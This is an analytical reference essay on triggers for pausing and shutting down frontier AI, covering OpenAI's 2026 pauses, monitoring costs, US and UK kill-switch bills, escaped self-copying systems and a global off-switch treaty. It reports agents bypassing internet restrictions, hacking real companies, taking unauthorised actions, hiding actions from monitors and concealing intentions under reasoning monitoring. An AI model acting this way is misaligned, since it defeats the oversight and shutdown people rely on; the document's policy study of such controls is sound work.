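Astra went on sale on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, two days after OpenAI concluded that it was a Critical model. Crossing that threshold required stronger safeguards but did not forbid release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead.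 The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. These are real improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one trick request in twelve, so the outer layers of monitoring matter.

On 20 September, 23 days after the big run had restarted, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much wider stop than the one in August. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI would resume only after staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had attacked the system further to look for others. It also permanently abandoned the model involved.

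The incident also tested the August rule. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If that alert was in the highest category, stopping the run took five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed. The wording "are expected to pause" doesn't make it clear that the person on duty must personally stop the run.

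OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such an exercise is a better restart test than a list of completed security work, because it can reveal a gap nobody thought to list. But OpenAI ran the test itself. METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in their pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

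A different kind of trigger stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. A rule against releasing a model that is less trustworthy than the last one is attractive because it does not require agreement on an acceptable absolute level of risk. But if the last model was untrustworthy, the rule allows a new one that is just as bad. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described a trade-off in which a model trained to stay strictly within its task may give up too easily when the task gets hard.

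### What the pauses cost

OpenAI published unusually good figures on how it allocated its computing power. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work used about a quarter of the assigned chips before the restrictions, and that the total number assigned fell by only about 2%.

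So a pause on one model mostly shifts work to other projects. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and some of what they learned will presumably help the next model. Such a pause therefore sets the developer back less than opponents fear and slows AI development less than supporters hope. Someone writing a trigger has to decide whether the aim is to contain one dangerous model or to give safety research time to catch up. Stopping work on the model is enough for the first aim, but the second also requires limiting the use of the chips or reserving them for safety work.

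Monitoring may slow a developer more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, though this varies a lot between tasks. A developer with a fixed number of chips would then get about 17% less of that work done for as long as the monitoring lasts, while a two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. A rival that skips the monitoring keeps that advantage permanently, which is a good reason for any agreement to cover monitoring as well as pauses. Even with monitoring, a developer can't be certain what a model intends. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes OpenAI's earlier finding that monitoring a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its intentions.

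Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. *Axios* (2026) reported that, in the same month, Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training environments after its models took several unauthorised actions, then resumed most of the training with closer monitoring.

By 30 November Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was also prepared to extend the delay in training its next model beyond January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and nothing in Appendix A seems to have required it. The company is still working on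 a policy for the overall speed of development, which is due in mid-January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

These cases show that developers will sometimes stop while their rivals continue. OpenAI did so twice in three months, and between the two pauses it released the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But every pause was short, and OpenAI's came after incidents that had already embarrassed the company and alarmed its customers. They offer little evidence about whether a developer would stop for six months because of a test result that only its own staff had seen.

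### Speed limits in law

A government can apply the same trigger to every developer in its territory, so none can use a domestic rival as an excuse to carry on. A trigger for slowing down is useful only if the government has the means to slow developers down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked policymakers for concrete safety requirements and auditors inside frontier companies.

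Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five main elements:

- mandatory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor.

He opposes a general pause.

The wait is the most original part. It is meant to keep AI systems that improve AI systems from advancing out of control, by limiting how quickly one model can follow another. Suppose a new model takes six months to build, and work on it starts only when the wait for the previous one ends. A 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted for itself, lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If AI help cut the building time to 30 days, a company could go through about 12 generations in a year without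 a wait, about eight with a 14-day wait, and only three with a 90-day wait. A wait of fixed length therefore slows development proportionally more when progress is fast, which is when people most need the time.

A regulator would have to define "much stronger", or a developer could advance in many small steps and never wait. Developers could still use the previous model during the wait, so research would slow but not stop. The law would also bind only companies in its jurisdiction. If a Chinese developer were six to twelve months behind and kept its pace, one 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone, though Amodei says the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

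David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had gone public in the same month, and risk assessments and resident evaluators are less of a burden for a company worth more than a trillion dollars than for a start-up. But the objection doesn't apply well to the waiting period, because only a company that has just built a much stronger model has to wait. Legislators could address most of the remaining objection by exempting developers far from the frontier, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on stricter rules, which would be odd if he were trying to lock in light regulation.

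### A plan for each level of political will

The appropriate trigger depends on who is willing to act on it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts scenarios by how much political will exists and how much time it allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who takes the danger seriously | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, enough for a strong international agreement | About ten years |
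| B | The American government, without such an agreement | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | A few months |
| D | A handful of staff at a company that mostly doesn't | Almost none |

Greenblatt's Plan A needs the same kind of agreement as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under Plan B, a government can protect its country's lead, for instance by securing models against theft, and then use that lead to proceed more cautiously. Under Plan C, the company has only its own lead to use, and it has to choose the moment carefully because it can use that lead only once. Under Plan D, perhaps ten people inside the company try to get it to adopt measures that barely disrupt its work, such as monitoring that doesn't delay any product.

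Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads is a Plan C commitment. It lasts only as long as the lead, and a company that shares first place with two others has almost no lead. Amodei's law would move the United States towards Plan B. The 30-minute rule would be useful under all four plans.

A developer can't choose which of these worlds it is in, and that can change while a model is in training. Its board could therefore write a version of its pause rule for each. If an agreement is in force, the rule might stop all large training runs until inspectors are satisfied. If the developer has only its own lead to rely on, the board might limit the pause to six weeks and decide beforehand what its researchers must find out in that time. Board members will be tempted to decide that they are in Plan D whenever a pause looks like a large sacrifice, so the board also needs to write down which events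 would move it from one version to another, such as a new law, a rival's verified pause, or the loss of its lead.

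## Planning to shut down a system

A pause mostly affects the developer's own staff, but a shutdown also affects everyone who relies on the system. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after the US export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and officials gave no specific details of their security concern. The company's other models stayed on, so customers could use those instead.

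Switching the models back on took much longer, and negotiations determined how long. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the administration first let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce".

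### Five sizes of shutdown

| What stops | Who can order it now | How long it takes | What else stops | Can anyone undo it? | What a rival sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The developer | Minutes to hours | Very little | Yes, from a saved copy | Usually nothing |
| One released model | The developer, or the US Commerce Department through export controls | Hours | Customers' work that depends on the model | Yes, if the developer keeps the files | The outage, almost at once |
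| One data centre | Its owner, and governments in a few special cases | Hours to days | Every other service in the building | Yes, more slowly | Perhaps a fall in power use, without the reason |
| A country's networks or AI systems | Leaders with emergency powers, mostly not written for AI | Hours to weeks | Payments, communications, hospital systems | Mostly, though some harm lasts | A national emergency, or preparation for war |
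| Frontier AI worldwide | Nobody | Months or years to agree | Possibly every service that uses a frontier model | Yes, unless someone has hidden a copy | Everything, because the rival has to take part |

The times for the last three rows are rough estimates. Even the action in the first row can go wrong. In September, OpenAI staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run by hand.

Governments can already cut off a data centre for some reasons unrelated to AI. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be ready to lose power in a grid emergency. An official worried about an AI model could not properly use that law unless there was also a grid emergency.

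A 1934 law lets an American president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under a 2004 law. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that an American president might also use the Defense Production Act to take control of the computing power that private developers need, though it is disputed whether the Act allows this.

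A government can shut down a country's internet quickly if a few companies run the networks. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access within hours and restored it about five days later. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. A country that runs its banks and hospitals on AI would lose much more from a shutdown. Cutting its internet connections also would not stop a model already running inside a data centre.

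### Why a shutdown is harder to plan than a pause

Shutting down a system causes greater losses as people come to depend on it. Under the expected-loss rule from the start of this reference, officials should stop a system when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the loss from a needless stop and *D* is the loss from leaving a dangerous system running. If *C* is 1 and *D* is 19, the threshold is 5%. If customers build so much on the model that *C* rises to 5, the threshold rises to about 21%. *D* may rise too, since a model used in hospitals can do more harm, but the threshold goes up if *C* grows by a larger proportion.

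A backup lowers *C*. If an older model could take over most of the work and reduce *C* from 5 to 2, the threshold would fall to just under 10%. Hospitals and banks would have to arrange the backup beforehand and practise using it. Pausing only training requires no backup, because customers keep the model they already have.

Shutting down an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 would mean finding every computer that runs a downloaded copy, and those computers could be anywhere.

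The evidence will also probably be in dispute when someone has to act. Anthropic and the government could argue about Fable 5 for 18 days because the model was off. If a model is copying itself and the number of copies doubles every six hours, each day of argument leaves 16 times as many to shut down. Any workable plan therefore has to let someone act first and hear objections afterwards, which makes mistakes more likely.

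### Kill-switch bills in Washington and London

In July 2026 Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed an American power of this kind. The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu said no law guaranteed that the largest developers could shut their systems down.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would require a company to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Homeland Security could change both definitions by rule.

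The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The incidents include:

- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
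- loss of control, which covers a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The first of these triggers requires a disaster, but a small act of disobedience could meet the last because its definition sets no minimum harm. The response must be proportionate, but the secretary also decides whether it is. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

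The bill doesn't clearly cover the case this reference began with, in which a developer has worrying test results but nothing has happened outside testing. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it doesn't list stopping a training run among its actions. OpenAI's July incident would be hard to classify because the models were in a test when they broke out and hacked real companies.

A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That maximum is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, the smallest the bill covers, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers could therefore afford to keep running during a dispute. Homeland Security could also refer the case to the attorney general, and a court order would probably worry those developers more than the fine.

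The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This keeps evidence for investigators and makes the shutdown reversible, but it also leaves a copy that someone could steal.

US Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards, but it wouldn't switch off existing ones.

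ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with a campaign group on a shutdown amendment to a British cyber security bill. The amendment, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American trigger, which is based on deaths and damage, this one would let the minister act before the worst of the harm.

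Sobel's version also requires more preparation. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving an order and would have to regularly practise carrying it out. They couldn't reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, whereas the American bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, the High Court could cancel the measures they imposed or award compensation. Lord Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

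A British minister can't close a data centre in Virginia, and British users depend heavily on American models. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would partly address this by letting ministers order an essential service, such as a power company, to stop using a supplier's product or disable it, wherever the supplier is based. Ministers could keep the order secret if national security required it. In February, an opposition MP had asked for a power to disable hardware and software, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records.

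The wider bill is less clear about AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill's definition of a regulated digital service covers generative AI.

### A government project that can stop itself

Some American advisers want the government to bring the development of AGI into one national project. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project could stop, without taking a position on whether creating one would be wise. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by telling a designated person, who would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

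The staff member would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would make the final decision. To restart, the technical teams would have to convince the board, probably more than a simple majority of its members, that continuing was safe.

This makes stopping easy and restarting hard, which seems right when a needless halt wastes an hour and a needless restart might do much more harm. If 500 people each had a 1% chance a year of raising a false alarm, the project would lose about five hours a year. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the rule, and suggests that staff could instead request a halt, with a quick review. Toyota has long let anyone on its production lines stop the line if they suspect a fault.

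The president could also order an immediate halt. The order would go through the same designated person, not by remote control, because the data centre would have no outside connection for an attacker to use. For urgent warnings to the president, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

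A separate geopolitics division would write plans for five crises: an unacceptable risk in the project's own AI, a threat of military action, an adversary's development of AGI, theft of the model, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

The first plan would have to cover what to tell China. A useful message would explain what had stopped and why, how China could verify the halt, and what the United States wanted in return. It would need enough detail to keep the halt from looking like a trick, but not so much that it might show China how to build the dangerous system. Officials should therefore decide beforehand which kinds of evidence they could share. They could send it through the new US–China incident channel.

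Hastings-Woodhouse expects that leaders might stop a run because it had alarmed an adversary. Such a halt would serve its purpose only if the adversary knew about it and believed it, but the isolation that protects the data centre from attack also makes the halt harder to check from outside.

Nuclear war plans are the nearest precedent for instructions of this kind. The first combined American plan, finished in 1960, was so rigid that it called for striking China even in a war it had not joined. Later presidents demanded more options. A shutdown plan that only allows for turning everything off would be similarly rigid, and a president might refuse to use it until too late. The American bill would have officials consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an earlier version.

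The comparison with nuclear forces fails in two ways. Nuclear crews answer to the president, but a shutdown order may go to private companies, some of them foreign. Missile warnings also come from sensors built for that purpose, while the first sign of a dangerous AI may be an odd test result that experts can explain in several ways.

### If the system is already loose

An AI system is harder to shut down if it has escaped, can copy itself to new servers and can adapt when people try to stop it. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a version of this problem and discussed electromagnetic pulse weapons. RAND's Michael Vermeer examined such measures in a 2025 report. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites that report for two of the most extreme: using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the global internet.

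Either measure would do enormous harm. An electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and hospital equipment as well as the targeted computers, and it would affect countries that had not agreed to it. Shutting down the internet would interrupt payments and supplies almost everywhere, and would also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response.

Neither measure would be sure to work. Barnett notes that some data centres have shielding against pulses. Without the internet, a system would have trouble spreading, but copies already running could continue wherever they had power. A single surviving copy might be enough for the system to spread again once people reconnected the networks. The lack of a reliable last resort is a good reason to spend money on earlier and smaller shutdowns.

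### An off switch for the whole world

MIRI calls the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere an "off switch". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would use such a switch. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

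The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and press everyone else to join. The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model. New training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models.

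Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip does 500 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A hundred groups of 16 working together with no loss of efficiency could reach the upper limit in two weeks, so the scheme depends partly on it staying hard to train one model across many sites.

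The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let people build dangerous models within the limits. Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike this restriction, but a limit on calculations would soon fail without it. They expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, possibly decades. They accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, and would build up to one in stages, starting with steps such as sharing information.

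A "compute pause button" would act on the chips instead of the models. In its most advanced form, a chip would work only while its location could be verified, or would run only approved tasks. No chip does either reliably yet. In the crude form, which is available now, operators disconnect the chips and a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Disconnecting them also stops all the useful work they were doing.

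Verification is in a similar state. As in Plan A, governments could find most large data centres and track new chips from the factories. But inspectors can't yet reliably tell training from ordinary use if a determined state tries to fool them, and states may not let them into military sites. They would also struggle to prove that a government had no secret research programme, although rivals might notice if many leading researchers disappeared from public work.

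No one can prove that a developer has deleted a model. Training creates many copies across many chips, and the weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A rival told that a dangerous model no longer exists would have to trust the developer's claim.

The treaty also has to balance reversibility against safety. The draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using AI, but a state that left the agreement could then resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give other countries time to respond, but few governments would destroy so much equipment over a danger they weren't sure of. The AI Futures Project's mutually assured compute destruction has the same problem, because leaders would have to be willing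 to give up their own data centres.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's August 2026 paper identifies 15 pathways by which governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Pathway | How it weakens a halt | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread | Governments can't find enough of them | Difficult |
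| Chip production spreads | New chips escape tracking | Difficult |
| States defeat chip monitoring | Inspectors can't trust the readings | Possible |
| Training across many sites improves | Small, unmonitored sites can work together | Difficult |
| Training methods improve | Dangerous models need fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| A new approach to AI appears, or longer running adds ability | Limits on training miss the danger | Almost impossible |
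| Research limits fail | Better methods keep arriving | Difficult |
| Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments must monitor use as well as training | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases such a model, or a thief copies it | Anyone with enough chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| A model that can survive by itself gets out | It may resist a shutdown | Almost impossible |
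| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses oppose a halt | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Possible |
| States refuse inspections | Nobody trusts an agreement | Possible |
| Nobody will punish cheating | States expect to get away with it | Possible |
| Power spreads to more countries, or America and China go to war | Agreement becomes harder or impossible | Difficult |

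The political failures are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones, because a government can change its mind about inspections but can't make researchers forget a method. The pathways also affect one another. For instance, wider chip ownership makes better training methods more dangerous because more people can use them in secret.

Estimates suggest that improvements in those methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations would fit under the MIRI draft's upper limit in about four years at the slow rate, and in a little over a year at the fast one. A government that expects to have four years to negotiate could therefore have little more than one.

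Building a dangerous model matters so much because a small cluster can run it, even though training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. METR found that Anthropic's models already speed up the company's progress considerably, so by this definition the option to shut down may already be partly lost. Deleting those models wouldn't restore it, since nobody could prove the deletion.

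No one knows where the point of no return is for any of these pathways. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now in ways that don't yet require them to stop anything: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chip use, following what new models can do, and talking to rivals.

### Costs, misuse and a rival that keeps running

A simple example shows when early preparation is worthwhile. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit a year, and the ability to halt AI would be worth 100 units if governments needed it. Each year of waiting carries a 10% chance that the option disappears unnoticed. Waiting three years saves 3 units but leaves only a 73% chance that a halt is still possible. If governments have a 20% chance of needing the option, waiting loses 5.4 units on average, more than it saves. If the chance is below about 11%, waiting is better. Someone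 who thinks the danger is very unlikely can therefore reject Barnett's advice without ignoring the argument about irreversibility.

The preparations may also have larger drawbacks than are first apparent. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would keep chips easy to locate, but it would make universities and start-ups depend on companies such as Microsoft and Google, which have their own AI businesses to protect. The growing influence of AI companies is one of the pathways the paper warns about.

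A government can also use emergency powers to bargain. Anthropic got its models back after making security commitments, and a government with less honest motives could use the same pressure to obtain censorship or a company's political support. MIRI answers the general worry about authoritarianism by arguing that an unrestrained race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't address the risk that a minister misuses a shutdown order next year. Sobel's deadlines, parliamentary debate and compensation do more to limit that risk, and the American bill would be better with similar terms.

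If a rival keeps running its models, a shutdown poses a different problem from a pause, because the developer may have to fall back on an older model. Suppose a developer that is three months ahead switches off its newest model and returns to one that is four months older. Its rival is then running a model a month ahead of anything the developer can use, even if the shutdown lasts only a week. The developer regains its lead if it can fix the newest model, but until then its customers may have weaker defences against hackers.

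Developers could narrow this gap by restoring access to a model in stages, as happened in June. A shutdown plan could name the hospitals, power companies and security teams that would regain access first. This order is reasonable if the danger is misuse by strangers. If the model is pursuing its own goals, restoring it first to organisations that run essential services would be one of the most dangerous options, so the plan needs a different list for that case.
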